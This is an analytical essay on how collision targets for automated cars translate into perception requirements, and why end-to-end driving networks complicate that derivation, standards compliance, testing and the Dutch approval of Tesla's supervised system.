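The chance of a dangerous run of misses, weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, is about 10⁻⁴ per approach. Salay and colleagues assumed a stopped vehicle at every junction, with junctions 500 metres apart, and that every dangerous run ends in a crash. The result is a probability limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, which at ten frames a second allows about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one in every 125 hours of driving, for this one situation.

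The derivation still shows where the risk comes from. Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the total, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. Their limit is high because 67 frames leave a wide margin for sampling error. If the miss rate held steady over another thousand or so crowded frames, the total would fall by almost 90% with no change to the detector.

The calculation also assumes that misses are independent of each other. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption suits only ordinary cars, since a detector that misses an oddly shaped vehicle once will probably miss it every time. If one stopped vehicle in a thousand were like that, the chance of a dangerous run of misses would be at least 10⁻³, ten times their figure.

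Yu and colleagues divide the risk by distance. They start with 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, an estimate from US accident rates, and assume that planning and the brakes add almost nothing to it because engineers can test them thoroughly in simulation. Like Salay and colleagues, they multiply probabilities along the chain from a perception fault to harm. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) criticised the SOTIF standard's treatment of such quantities. According to Yu and colleagues' summary, they said that the standard misused conditional probabilities.

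One analysis used recorded motorway traffic and the RSS formula to estimate how often losing sight of a vehicle for one second would lead to a collision at each distance. The permitted rate of missed vehicles is strictest nearby, at 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ an hour within 25 metres and 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ between 25 and 50 metres. Between 175 and 200 metres it is 1.56 × 10⁻³, about 300 times looser than in the nearest band. A single limit strict enough for nearby vehicles would waste effort on distant ones that the car has ample time to find again. These figures leave out false detections, although a phantom vehicle can cause hard braking in front of real traffic.

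### From perception to its sensors and networks

A requirement on perception as a whole still has to be translated into requirements for the teams that build its parts. Yu and colleagues studied a tracker that combines a camera detector with a lidar detector. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the tracker's performance among properties of the two detectors, such as accuracy and the rate of missed objects, according to how much each adds on average. They replaced growing proportions of each detector's output with the true values and measured how the tracker improved. They had first tried replacing the output with zeros, but the tracker stopped working.

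Misses by the lidar detector affected the tracker's misses almost eight times as much as misses by the camera detector did. The resulting requirements allow the lidar detector to miss 3.5% of objects and the camera detector 9.7%. Yu and colleagues then tested the tracker with detections altered to meet these limits. They report a miss rate of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ and conclude that it meets the requirement of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶, but the reported rate is more than 20 times higher. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the requirement is a rate per hour and the result is a rate per frame.

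Shahbeigi and colleagues go from a run of 143 bad frames to the accuracy of a single frame. They assume that errors persist, with a growth factor of 1.05 per frame, and require the probability of a full run to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Their result matches the formula

P¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³ < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where P is the error rate of the first frame and 10,153 is the number of 5% increases that accumulate over the run. Solving it gives P = 0.027, or an accuracy of 97.3%. They offer no evidence for 1.05, and the answer is very sensitive to it. A factor of 1.04 would allow an error rate of 5.3%, and 1.06 only 1.4%.

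They then set the requirement at 88.9%, which permits four times as many errors as the calculation does. They justify this with safeguards elsewhere in the car and offline validation results but quantify neither, so the last step from collision rate to training target is a matter of judgement. Their requirements on recall (the share of real lane markings that the network finds) and precision (the share of its detections that are real) still use the stricter limit.

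### The same pedestrian without the interface

If the modular stack in the pedestrian example is replaced by one network that takes camera images and returns a planned path, the 10⁻⁷ requirement stays the same. Engineers can also apply the physics to the path, which must stop the car at least 2 metres short of the pedestrian when she is 25 metres away. The extra half metre for position error no longer applies because the network does not report a position.

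A requirement on the path is better in one respect, because it counts only the errors that change the driving. A perception module that places the pedestrian at 37 metres when she is at 40 breaks the half-metre rule, even if the planner responds by braking a little early. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the limits they derive for individual detectors may be stricter than is necessary for safety.

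The engineers cannot divide the 10⁻⁷ target within the network, however. If they allotted 5 × 10⁻⁸ each to the early and late layers, no test would show whether the early layers had met their target, because the numbers passed between the two groups have no agreed meaning. The layers are also not independent channels, since developers train them together and they work in sequence on the same images. The network as a whole therefore has to meet the 10⁻⁷ target.

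Only part of Salay and colleagues' missed-frame method applies to an end-to-end system. Engineers can count the frames in which the system plans a path that fails to stop, and the five frames of lost braking that lead to a crash depend on the vehicle's speed and brakes. The other nine frames came from a documented setting in the tracker. An end-to-end network may also retain information from earlier frames, but no one sets how many, and the number may differ between a pedestrian in daylight and one at dusk. Engineers would have to estimate it by experiment for each version of the network.

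A test of the path also needs an independent record of where the pedestrian was, because the same plan to continue at 50 km/h can be correct on an empty street and fatal on an occupied one. The record can come from a surveyed test track, a simulator, a separate lidar or people who label the recordings. Testing a perception module requires the same record, but developers can then test the planner separately on millions of synthetic object lists, without images. An end-to-end system needs images and a record for every test, so developers have to do some of the labelling in testing that they avoided in training.

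When the car fails to stop for a pedestrian, the engineers have only the input images and the output path. The network may have missed her, detected her but predicted that she would wait, or predicted that she would cross and still planned to keep going. All three produce the same path, so the engineers cannot tell whether perception or decision-making failed.

Developers of end-to-end systems can fairly object that the published derivations do not end in a car known to meet its target. One allows a crash every 125 hours, another misses its own limit, and the York study relaxes a calculated figure by judgement. But because the derivations have separate steps, outsiders can find these weaknesses and ask for more crowded frames or for evidence behind the factor of 1.05. According to Guan and colleagues, most public evidence for the safety of end-to-end systems consists of benchmark results.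 A good benchmark score is evidence of better driving, but nobody has derived the pass mark from a tolerated collision rate.

Safety engineers can divide the safety argument for an end-to-end car into parts, even if they cannot divide the network. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), from the University of Warwick, does this with 5M1E, a factory quality-control scheme whose categories are man, machine, material, method, measurement and environment. These categories help a company check that it has evidence about its staff, data and test methods. They do not correspond to stages between the camera and the path, so an engineer cannot use them to work out how many encounters in ten million each stage may get wrong.

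### What stops working

The middle column of this table assumes a stack that meets the sole-route condition. Without it, each entry below the first is weaker.

| Task | Modular stack | End-to-end system |
|---|---|---|
| Limit failures of the whole car to 10⁻⁷ | Possible | Possible |
| Share out that limit | Each module gets a share | No parts to receive shares |
| Set a tolerance for position error | 0.5 m, from the planner's margin | No reported position |
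| Count frequent small errors | Missed frames | Bad paths only |
| Find the part that failed | Compare each module's log with the truth | Images and path only |
| Test planning without sensor data | Use invented object lists | Not possible |
| Retest after retraining perception | Perception, then recalculate | The whole system |
| Buy perception separately | Contract on range and error | No output to name in a contract |

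Removing the interface also takes away a simple and decisive debugging experiment. Engineers with a modular stack can replay a failed encounter and replace the pedestrian's reported position with the true one, much as Yu and colleagues did with their detectors. If the car now stops, perception was at fault, and the team collects more images of people in that light or posture. If it still drives on, the fault lies in a later module, and more images won't help. An end-to-end network has no reported position to replace. Its developers can change the scene in a simulator and see whether the car stops for a pedestrian in a brighter coat. But the coat may change the network's estimate of whether she will step out as well as make her easier to detect, so the result only hints at the cause. Without a diagnosis, they have to guess which data to add, retrain, and check that the car still handles everything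 it handled before.

Developers also have to redo more of the safety evidence after retraining an end-to-end system. Salay and colleagues designed their safety case so that a new detector affects only the lowest-level claims, which concern missed frames. In their stopped-vehicle example, the developers would run the new version on the same 1,546 frames and recalculate the limits above, but keep the 14-frame threshold and the estimate of how often the car meets a stopped vehicle. With an end-to-end system, a new version trained to recognise cyclists better may also follow other cars more closely or brake later for pedestrians. Its developers can save labour by automating the simulated tests and rerunning them all, but real driving by the previous version counts as evidence for the new one only if someone can show that the two behave alike.

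Carmakers buy many of their parts from suppliers, under contracts that need terms both sides can measure. A carmaker could order a perception system that confirms pedestrians by 25.5 metres and places them within half a metre, in stated weather, and test it on a track before paying. If a car later hit someone, the carmaker could check the logs to see whether the supplier had kept to the contract. With an end-to-end system, the carmaker has to buy the whole driving function or none of it. The contract can still cover the planned path, and the carmaker can still use the logs to tell a bad path from weak brakes. But it can't replace the perception half with a competitor's, or hold one supplier responsible for perception and another for driving decisions. Bosch's separate blocks do not fully solve this, because a contract cannot rest on interfaces that change with each training run.

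## Safety standards and vehicle-level requirements

The functional safety standard ISO 26262 divides a car into parts, as contracts between carmakers and suppliers do. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electronics or software. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often it could arise and how easily a driver could control it. These ratings determine its automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. The safety goal for the hazard, and every requirement engineers derive from that goal, takes the same level. Higher levels require stricter methods. For instance, software at level C should degrade gracefully when something fails, and software at level D should also have an independent channel running in parallel.

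### The 2017 argument

Salay and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, concluded in 2017 that end-to-end driving does not fit this standard. Their argument runs as follows:

1. ISO 26262 assumes that software has a stable hierarchy of components with defined interactions.
2. An end-to-end network has no unit that engineers can develop separately from the whole.
3. Any units that someone finds inside the trained network emerged in training and can change when developers retrain it.
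4. The standard should therefore not encourage end-to-end use.

ISO 26262 assumes that software is organized as a hierarchy of parts. The hierarchy lets a human assessor understand a complex program one part at a time, and it lets engineers combine proofs about the parts, as in the assume-guarantee rule. Salay and colleagues studied the first edition, but the second, from 2018, keeps the assumption. It requires a specification of the software's safety requirements, verification of the software units both individually and working together, and tests of the software in its hardware (Salako and Muhammad, 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*).

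Hawke and colleagues at Wayve replied that core safety tools should still apply "with some thoughtful adaptation". Salay and colleagues had already examined how much adaptation machine learning would need. The software part of the standard lists 75 development techniques, 34 for single units and 41 for the architecture that connects them. Some of the unit techniques work unchanged on a neural network. For example, engineers can inject faults by breaking links or altering weights. A walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together, needs a substitute, and a rule against reusing variable names does not apply to a network. But Salay and colleagues assumed that programmers would still write the architecture. If one network does the whole driving task, the 41 architectural techniques apply only to the code around it.

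Whether an end-to-end network lacks separate units depends on how engineers define a unit. Hawke and colleagues argue that safety depends on an architecture in which the network is only one part. On that view, the whole network is one unit alongside the cameras, the path-following controller and the safety layers that Wayve also proposes. Salay and colleagues had anticipated something like this when they noted that ISO 26262 restricts the size of components and requires each to have a coherent purpose, so developers cannot put an entire system into a single component and claim to have an architecture. Wayve's design keeps a hierarchy in the vehicle, but an assessor still can't examine perception, prediction and planning separately.

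The 2017 paper's example was NVIDIA's steering network, which had no named stages. UniAD and Waymo's current system have them, and engineers can check a detection block's output against what is actually on the street. But they cannot develop that block independently, because training adjusts it together with the others. Such designs therefore weaken the objection but do not remove it.

The claim about unstable structure is right for units that a researcher discovers after training. Salay and colleagues pointed out that training on the same data can produce different solutions, and that two solutions may behave alike while differing greatly inside. But the claim is wrong for outputs that developers define in advance, such as a pedestrian's position in metres, because these keep their meaning from version to version. Hawke and colleagues did not make this argument and instead listed the interpretation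 of failures among the unsolved challenges of learned driving. They gave the example of a car that fails to stop at a traffic light, either because it associates the light with the wrong vehicle or because bad weather hides the light. They wrote that telling such causes apart "will enable verification", conceding that in 2021 developers could not yet do it reliably.

Salay and colleagues added that an end-to-end system may, in some cases, need an exponentially larger training set than a programmed architecture. At Wayve, Hawke and colleagues also look to scale. They expect safety arguments to rest on a large and changing body of empirical evidence, and cite medicine as a precedent. The comparison supports their case on opacity, since doctors use some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. It is weaker on retraining, because a driving network changes with each version, while a drug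 keeps its formula after the trial. Serious driving failures are so rare that testing every version on outcomes alone is very expensive. Hawke and colleagues hoped for ways to revalidate new versions quickly and called this an open question.

The 2017 recommendation was also narrower than a ban. It was based on a mismatch between end-to-end networks and the assumptions of one standard, and a standards body can revise that standard to remove the mismatch.

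### What the later standards require

Four later documents extend or supplement ISO 26262. Salako and Muhammad and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* describe their contents.

| Document | Subject | What it requires of components |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Malfunctions in electronics and software | Requirements and verification for software units and their integration |
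| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards from inadequate performance with nothing broken | Design, verification and validation measures for functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Boundaries and interfaces for AI components, checks on training and test data, monitoring in use |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Automated driving systems that need no constant human supervision | Safety evidence and validation for AI algorithms, treated as software components |
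| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Evidence for claims about the subsystems that matter to autonomy |

None of the later documents rules out an end-to-end system, but all of them still refer to parts of a system. ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 accept a neural network as a component and do not include the 2017 paper's objection to a network that does everything. A developer could treat the whole network as one component that takes in camera images and outputs a planned path. The requirement to define interfaces would then apply only to the images and the path, not to anything the network computes in between.

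ISO 21448 and UL 4600 fit end-to-end systems less easily. ISO 21448 lists verification methods for sensing, the planning algorithm, actuation and the integrated system. The maker of an end-to-end car can test its cameras, its brakes and the complete car, but has no separate planning algorithm to test. UL 4600 has separate headings for sensing, perception, prediction and planning. Developers can choose their argument under each heading, so an end-to-end developer can use evidence about the whole car, but has to explain how it applies to perception.

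The Warwick framework, co-written by a safety engineer from Wayve, acknowledges the gap, repeating an earlier warning that developers of such novel systems can hardly rely on standards alone because validated standards and guidance are lacking. The later documents accommodate end-to-end networks, but they give developers no replacement for deriving a perception requirement from a collision target.

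### Dividing the development process instead of the software

Engineers who can't divide the network into parts can still divide the work of developing it. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) builds on system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that treats a system as a control loop. Analysts look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that a controller fails to give, gives wrongly, gives at the wrong time or maintains for the wrong length of time. When analysts apply STPA to an end-to-end car in the usual way, they treat the whole network as one controller and cannot examine how it works inside.

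UniSTPA treats the developers' own decisions as control actions too. It covers five stages: gathering information about scenes, preparing data, training, verification and deployment. Kou and colleagues applied it on paper to a motorway driving function that needs a driver only when it asks for one. They listed four kinds of loss and six hazards, then gave 14 examples of unsafe actions. From some of these they worked back to causes and forward to requirements:

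| Stage | Unsafe action | One cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Training scenes omit vehicles weaving at motorway ramps | Poor understanding of how drivers weave there | A library of ramp scenes from several regions |
| Training | Perception misses small debris on the road | Too few recordings of debris | A dedicated dataset with labelling standards |
| Verification | The validator misses conflicts between paths in dense traffic | Too few complex scenes in the test library | A library of critical scenes with coverage criteria |
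| Deployment | The car leaves its ODD without prompting the driver | Badly chosen thresholds for a takeover | Takeover decisions based on the remaining margin |

This catches mistakes that an analysis of the finished car would find late or miss. An assessor can also check whether a debris dataset exists without understanding the network's weights. But none of the published requirements contains a number like the 25.5 metres in the pedestrian example. UniSTPA gives no way to work out how many recordings of debris are enough, and Kou and colleagues leave quantitative analysis to future work.

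The method also depends partly on structure that a pure end-to-end system lacks. Kou and colleagues limit it to what they call modular end-to-end systems, which keep explicit interfaces between jointly trained modules. Much of the analysis could carry over to a network without modules, because only three of the 14 unsafe actions concern a named module inside the network. The on-road monitoring they propose could carry over only in part. It covers the car's motion, the planned path and the quality of perception, and the last of these requires some perception output to monitor.

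The Warwick framework divides the work more finely, in a case study of Wayve's driving system. It uses Assurance 2.0, a way of writing safety cases in which writers must record possible objections, called defeaters, and either answer them or accept them as remaining risks. The case starts from the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It then replaces this with the claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements, supported by a side claim that the requirements are complete and correct. The argument next splits into three phases (requirements, verification and the period after deployment), which contain 15 steps in total. Each step has ten parts, two for each of five factors such as people and methods: one covers the factor and the other covers how it is measured. A full case therefore has at least 150 parts.

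The published case study shows three portions of this structure. The first covers the documents that record requirements, including the ODD and the intended behaviour. The second covers the people who run the tests, with their résumés as evidence, assessed by checking their qualifications. The third covers methods for monitoring cars in use, investigating incidents and releasing updates, with audit reports as evidence. All of this belongs in a safety case, since an unqualified test manager can undermine good tests, but none of it shows how often the car stops for a pedestrian. According to the paper that presents the framework, its measures are qualitative and insufficient for complex evidence.

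The safety argument depends heavily on the side claim that the requirements are complete and correct. In a modular stack, engineers can support this claim by showing how each perception requirement follows from the safety goal. Wayve's system has no component requirements to cover anything the behavioural requirements omit, so the behavioural requirements must be complete by themselves.

### Approval of the whole vehicle

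Regulators had moved towards judging behaviour as well. In the EU, a vehicle authority must approve a type of vehicle or component before it is used on the road. According to the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles and the authority checks them once they are in use.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the approval rules for automated driving systems. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) examines how the regulation deals with systems whose behaviour nobody can fully inspect or verify in a laboratory. The regulation limits each system to an operational design domain (ODD) and tests the behaviour of the complete system in scenarios instead of the mechanisms of individual components. It also moves part of the checking to public roads and to surveillance after sale. Eriksson concludes that the approval process never resolves the uncertainty,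 and that the public have become subjects in an experiment that continues after the cars go on sale.

Scenario tests suit an end-to-end system because they check only how the car behaves, such as whether it stops in time when a dummy pedestrian steps off the kerb. With a modular stack, engineers can also combine a pass with measured detection rates in rain or at dusk to estimate what would happen in scenes they did not stage. But with an end-to-end system, they have to assume that the network will treat those scenes like the staged ones.

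The EU and many countries outside it apply United Nations regulations that cover some functions separately. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within a lane and prompts the driver to take over when necessary. Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer, brake and accelerate while the driver remains responsible and must keep watching the road.

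### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

On 10 April 2026 RDW approved Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" as a driver assistance system and stressed that the car is not self-driving. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but sensors check that their eyes are on the road and their hands are available. RDW also said that the European and American software versions are not comparable, so Elluswamy's description of a single network may not fit the approved version in every detail.

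Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026) reported that the approval falls under UN Regulation 171. Some of the system's functions go beyond that regulation, so RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, also used an exemption in Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), describes the exemption as a route to market for new technology that existing rules do not accommodate. The maker must show that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require. The approval is valid only in the Netherlands until the member states vote on it, although other countries may recognise it for their own roads.

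RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* is the fullest public account of the evidence. RDW tested the system for more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather, and made more than 1,000 test runs. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with the system in Europe. It compared test vehicles with the system to recent Tesla models without it, and its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. After approval, it required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

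All of this evidence concerns driving, and RDW mentions no perception output in its account. RDW says it cannot publish some commercially sensitive information, so its engineers may have seen more. The comparison also measures a car and its driver together, so a supervised system can look safe because the driver corrects it, and drivers of test vehicles may pay closer attention than ordinary owners. RDW does not explain how its analysis allowed for this. It also made its claim more cautious. In April it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems because of its strict driver monitoring, but in its later explanation it called the system "at least as safe".

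RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without any relevant incidents. That is about 600 kilometres per car. RDW did not define "relevant incident" or say for how many of those kilometres the system was driving.

### Objections and investigations

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, wrote to the European Commission in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) that research had found no convincing evidence that assisted driving improves safety beyond what the emergency braking and lane-departure systems already mandatory in the EU provide. It also objected that the member states' committee would decide in private. If the committee authorises the system, the Commission must then propose changes to Regulation 171, so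 the vote on one product would also affect the rules for all such products. ETSC supported a request by the United Kingdom and Japan to pause UN work on extending that regulation.

ETSC also pointed to two investigations by the US road safety agency, NHTSA, one of which concerns traffic violations by Tesla's system, including driving through red lights. An investigator can tell from video that a car ran a red light but not why, a problem Hawke and colleagues had listed as unsolved.

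In the other investigation, NHTSA suspects that the system may fail to detect when glare or something else degrades its cameras' view, or fail to warn the driver. Expecting it to do so is close to a requirement on perception, because it concerns what the car can see as well as where it goes. Investigators can still test it from outside by obscuring a camera and checking for the warning. The warning does not show which pedestrians the network has missed, but it is a checkable output that a developer can add to an end-to-end system.

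ETSC sent RDW nine questions about the safety evidence, driver monitoring, night driving, conditions in other countries and the US investigations. None concerned how reliably the system detects pedestrians or whether anyone could read its estimate of the street. Other regulators also judged the system by its driving. According to Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa*, which relays emails obtained by Reuters, a Swedish official was surprised that the car could exceed speed limits, a Finnish official wondered about hands-free driving at 80 km/h on icy roads, and a Danish official praised its performance in Copenhagen's rush hour. Officials also asked how it would handle elk. A supplier of a separate perception system could answer with a detection range for elk, whereas an end-to-end developer would have to stage encounters with model elk, or simulate them, and report how the car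 behaved.

According to ETSC, Reuters reported on 15 June that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. The Dutch infrastructure minister explained the approval to parliament the next day. RDW then published its account, emphasising that it had verified Tesla's data and had not relied on it alone. ETSC wrote to transport ministers that month that no public evidence supported RDW's claim of a safety benefit.

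The clearest change since then concerns behaviour. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that on 3 November RDW approved Tesla's request to cap speeding at 10% over the limit instead of 50%. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, that lowers the maximum from 75 to 55 km/h. With the half-second delay and braking rate from the earlier pedestrian example, the stopping distance falls from about 47 metres to 27. A speed rule can therefore reduce the distance at which the car must detect a pedestrian by about 20 metres without setting any requirement for perception, and an inspector can check compliance with a speed gun.

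Other countries followed the Netherlands while the EU vote was delayed. By June, Lithuania and Estonia had authorised the system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026). In September Slovenia became the sixth member state to approve it, by recognising the Dutch decision without running its own tests, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*. Italy's endorsement in November brought the total to 12 of 27 (Prior, 2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ*). EU-wide approval needs at least 15 member states that together hold 65% of the EU's population.

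The committee discussed the system at two meetings without voting. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the next meeting had moved from 1 December to 7 December, and then to 15 December. Tesla had meanwhile renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe because regulators objected to the old name. On 1 December, ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) still described a vote on the 15th as only possible.

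### Whether any rule requires readable perception outputs

None of these standards or regulations requires a developer to expose the street estimate that its planner acts on. ISO 26262 comes closest among the standards because it requires evidence for each software unit, but the developer decides what counts as a unit. Regulation 2022/1426 focuses mainly on the behaviour of the complete vehicle, as does RDW's published evidence for Tesla.

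UN Regulation 157 comes closest to setting a perception requirement. The maker of a lane-keeping system must declare how far ahead the system can detect other road users, and the distance must be at least 46 metres for a system that drives at up to 60 km/h. Testers then check the declared range. A modular stack can meet this requirement directly, since its object list shows when the system first detects a vehicle.

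The check is hard to apply to an end-to-end system because the car's driving need not reveal whether it has detected an obstacle. At 60 km/h, a car with the delay and brakes of the earlier example needs about 32 metres to stop, so it can sensibly hold its speed when an obstacle is 46 metres away. The maker could add an output that reports objects, as Tesla's engineers can by prompting their network, and testers could confirm that it reports one at 46 metres. But the car would pass even if the planner did not use that output. To rule this out, a regulation would also have to require a dependence test, in which testers change the reported object and see whether the planned path changes with it.

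## How much testing a system without components needs

Regulators who judge a car by its driving, as RDW did with Tesla's, have to decide how much driving is enough. If a car causes some harm A times per kilometre on average, the chance that it drives a distance d without causing any is e^(−Ad), which falls to 5% when d reaches 3.0/A. Anyone who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below A therefore needs the car to drive about three times the average distance between such events at that rate, 1/A, without causing one. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO 21448 uses the same formula. The standard's worked example uses 67% confidence, which takes 1.1 times the average distance.

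Germany had 4.0 road deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, or one every 250 million kilometres, according to *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021). A car would have to drive 750 million kilometres without a death to show that it is safer than human drivers, or about 1.2 billion with one death. Gottschalk and colleagues also assume that people will want machines to be at least ten times safer than human drivers, which would take 7.5 billion kilometres without a death to show. For motorways with one fatal accident every 662 million kilometres, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, cite a test distance of 6.62 billion kilometres. Human drivers would have ten fatal accidents on average over that distance, so a car could have four and still be shown to be safer at the 5% level.

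### The 2016 result

Engineers can reach a much lower failure rate with the same data if they can show that a crash requires several things to go wrong together. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) use this idea to argue against end-to-end systems in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. Their company, Mobileye, sells modular systems and benefits from this result, but the proofs are short and readers can check them.

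Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua first consider testing a system as a whole to find out whether it fails on a fraction ε of examples or on twice that. This takes on the order of 1/ε examples, however the system was trained. A system that fails on 2ε of examples has its first failure after about 1/(2ε) examples on average, and with far fewer examples the two cases look the same. At the limit of 10⁻⁷ per encounter from the pedestrian example, a system has a 99% chance of getting through 100,000 encounters without a failure, and a system that fails twice as often has a 98% chance. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training to need several orders of magnitude more examples than testing.

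They then look at a collision with another vehicle in a modular stack. It happens if a vehicle is in a dangerous position (event z₂) and the detector misses it (event z₁), so

P[collision] = P[z₂] × P[z₁ | z₂].

The last factor is hard to measure because dangerous positions are rare. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the detector misses vehicles in dangerous positions no more often than vehicles in general. Engineers can then use the overall miss rate, which they can measure on every parked car in every image. They can't do this with a pure end-to-end system, because it plans the same path whether or not it has detected a tractor on the verge.

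A second detector that uses radar adds another factor to the product of probabilities. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call an event c-approximately independent of earlier events if their happening multiplies its probability by at most c. The probability that T such events all happen is at most the product of their separate probabilities, each multiplied by c. For three events at 10⁻⁶ each and c = 1.1, this bound is 1.33 × 10⁻¹⁸ (the paper gives 1.34).

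Their main result replaces the true probabilities with measured ones. Let p̂ₜ be the share of m test examples in which event t occurred. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P[all T events] ≤ ∏ cₜ × ( p̂ₜ + √(2 p̂ₜ ln(T/δ) / m) + 4 ln(T/δ) / m ).

Suppose a camera channel and a radar channel can each stop the car without the other, and neither misses anything in one million examples. With T = 2 and δ = 0.05, each bracket comes to 4 ln 40 ÷ 10⁶, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The bound on both channels missing the same obstacle depends on how closely their errors are linked:

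| Link between the channels | Bound on a joint miss |
|---|---|
| Independent (c = 1) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One miss makes the other up to 100 times likelier (c = 100) | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Fully correlated | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Confirming 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ by testing the whole system would take about 14 billion examples without a failure. A million are enough if the channels are independent, but if they are fully correlated, the second channel adds nothing.

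### Three premises

The assumption about dangerous positions is reasonable for the tractor, because a vehicle just ahead looks large. It is much weaker for a child who runs out from behind a van, since the child is dangerous because the cameras could not see her. The car's own behaviour matters too. A car that detects a stopped lorry early slows down, so a disproportionate share of the lorries that end up close in front of a fast-moving car are ones it missed. Putze and colleagues warned more generally, and Betschinske and colleagues repeat, that the probabilities in such a chain can depend on the system, because the system influences which situations it enters. A larger c can account for the effect, but engineers can only estimate c from misses in dangerous situations, and they lack those data.

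Multiplying failure probabilities also assumes that the system fails only when its components fail together. That holds for redundant sensors but not for the successive stages of a modular stack, where one bad forecast can cause a crash even if perception was perfect, so the stages' failure probabilities add up. In the pedestrian example, prediction and planning had a 3 × 10⁻⁸ share of the failure probability, which takes 100 million test cases without a failure to confirm. Engineers can easily generate those as invented object lists, but dividing a system into stages does not by itself reduce how many they need. The reduction comes from the redundant channel and from being able to count harmless misses.

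The full car brings in one more term. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that, if all the modules work together at least half the time,

P[car fails] ≤ 2 × (sum of the module failure probabilities) + P[car fails | every module worked].

Their example of the last term is a burst tyre, and they assume such events are rare enough to ignore. But the term also covers every crash in which the object list was correct but omitted something that mattered, such as the phone in a pedestrian's hand, and every crash caused by a badly chosen requirement. Module tests cannot reveal these problems, because the modules pass. If engineers measure the term directly, a million clean drives bound it at 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ by the same inequality. That is more than 500 times the bound for the two channels at c = 100, so the guarantee for the whole car is hardly better than a direct test would give. Showing that the term is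 small requires another kind of argument, such as a careful analysis of what the interface omits.

### Channels that fail together

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how often pairs of neural networks make mistakes on the same image, using handwritten letters and small photographs of animals and vehicles. They expressed this as a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Pairs trained on the same images had a correlation of 0.71 on the letters and about 0.74 on the photographs. Giving the two networks different architectures or starting weights made almost no difference. Training them on separate images lowered the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65. An extra training penalty could reduce the average correlation to zero, but in these preliminary trials it made the individual networks worse. Using views of three-dimensional digits from several directions,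 a toy version of different sensors, helped more, though not enough to achieve the hoped-for saving in test data.

If two channels each fail with a small probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, the chance that both fail is about ρp + p². At p = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ and ρ = 0.58, the second channel removes only about 40% of the failures. By the same formula, c is roughly 1 + ρ/p. At this failure rate, an allowance of c = 100 therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.0015, hundreds of times lower than the values in the experiment.

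These networks got between 9% and 34% of their images wrong, and it would be a mistake to apply 0.58 to a camera and a radar that each miss one obstacle in 70,000. Gottschalk and colleagues say that their results do not carry over directly to physically different sensors. Radar works in glare that blinds a camera, but sensors with different physics can still have a large c. Suppose, with invented figures, that dense fog occurs 0.1% of the time, that each channel misses 1% of obstacles in fog and five in a million otherwise, and that their errors are independent within each kind of weather. Each channel then has the same overall miss rate as before, 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, but the joint rate is 10⁻⁷, and c is about 440.

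Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving two channels are nearly uncorrelated, and so that c is small, takes about as many examples as testing the combined system directly. In the example with a million clean images, confirming the independence behind the figure of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ would take more than ten billion paired examples. The modular argument therefore needs evidence that isn't statistical, such as an analysis of what can blind both sensors at once. Engineers can write that analysis only if they can see inside the system, and Betschinske and colleagues give the redundancy method their lowest mark for use on a black box.

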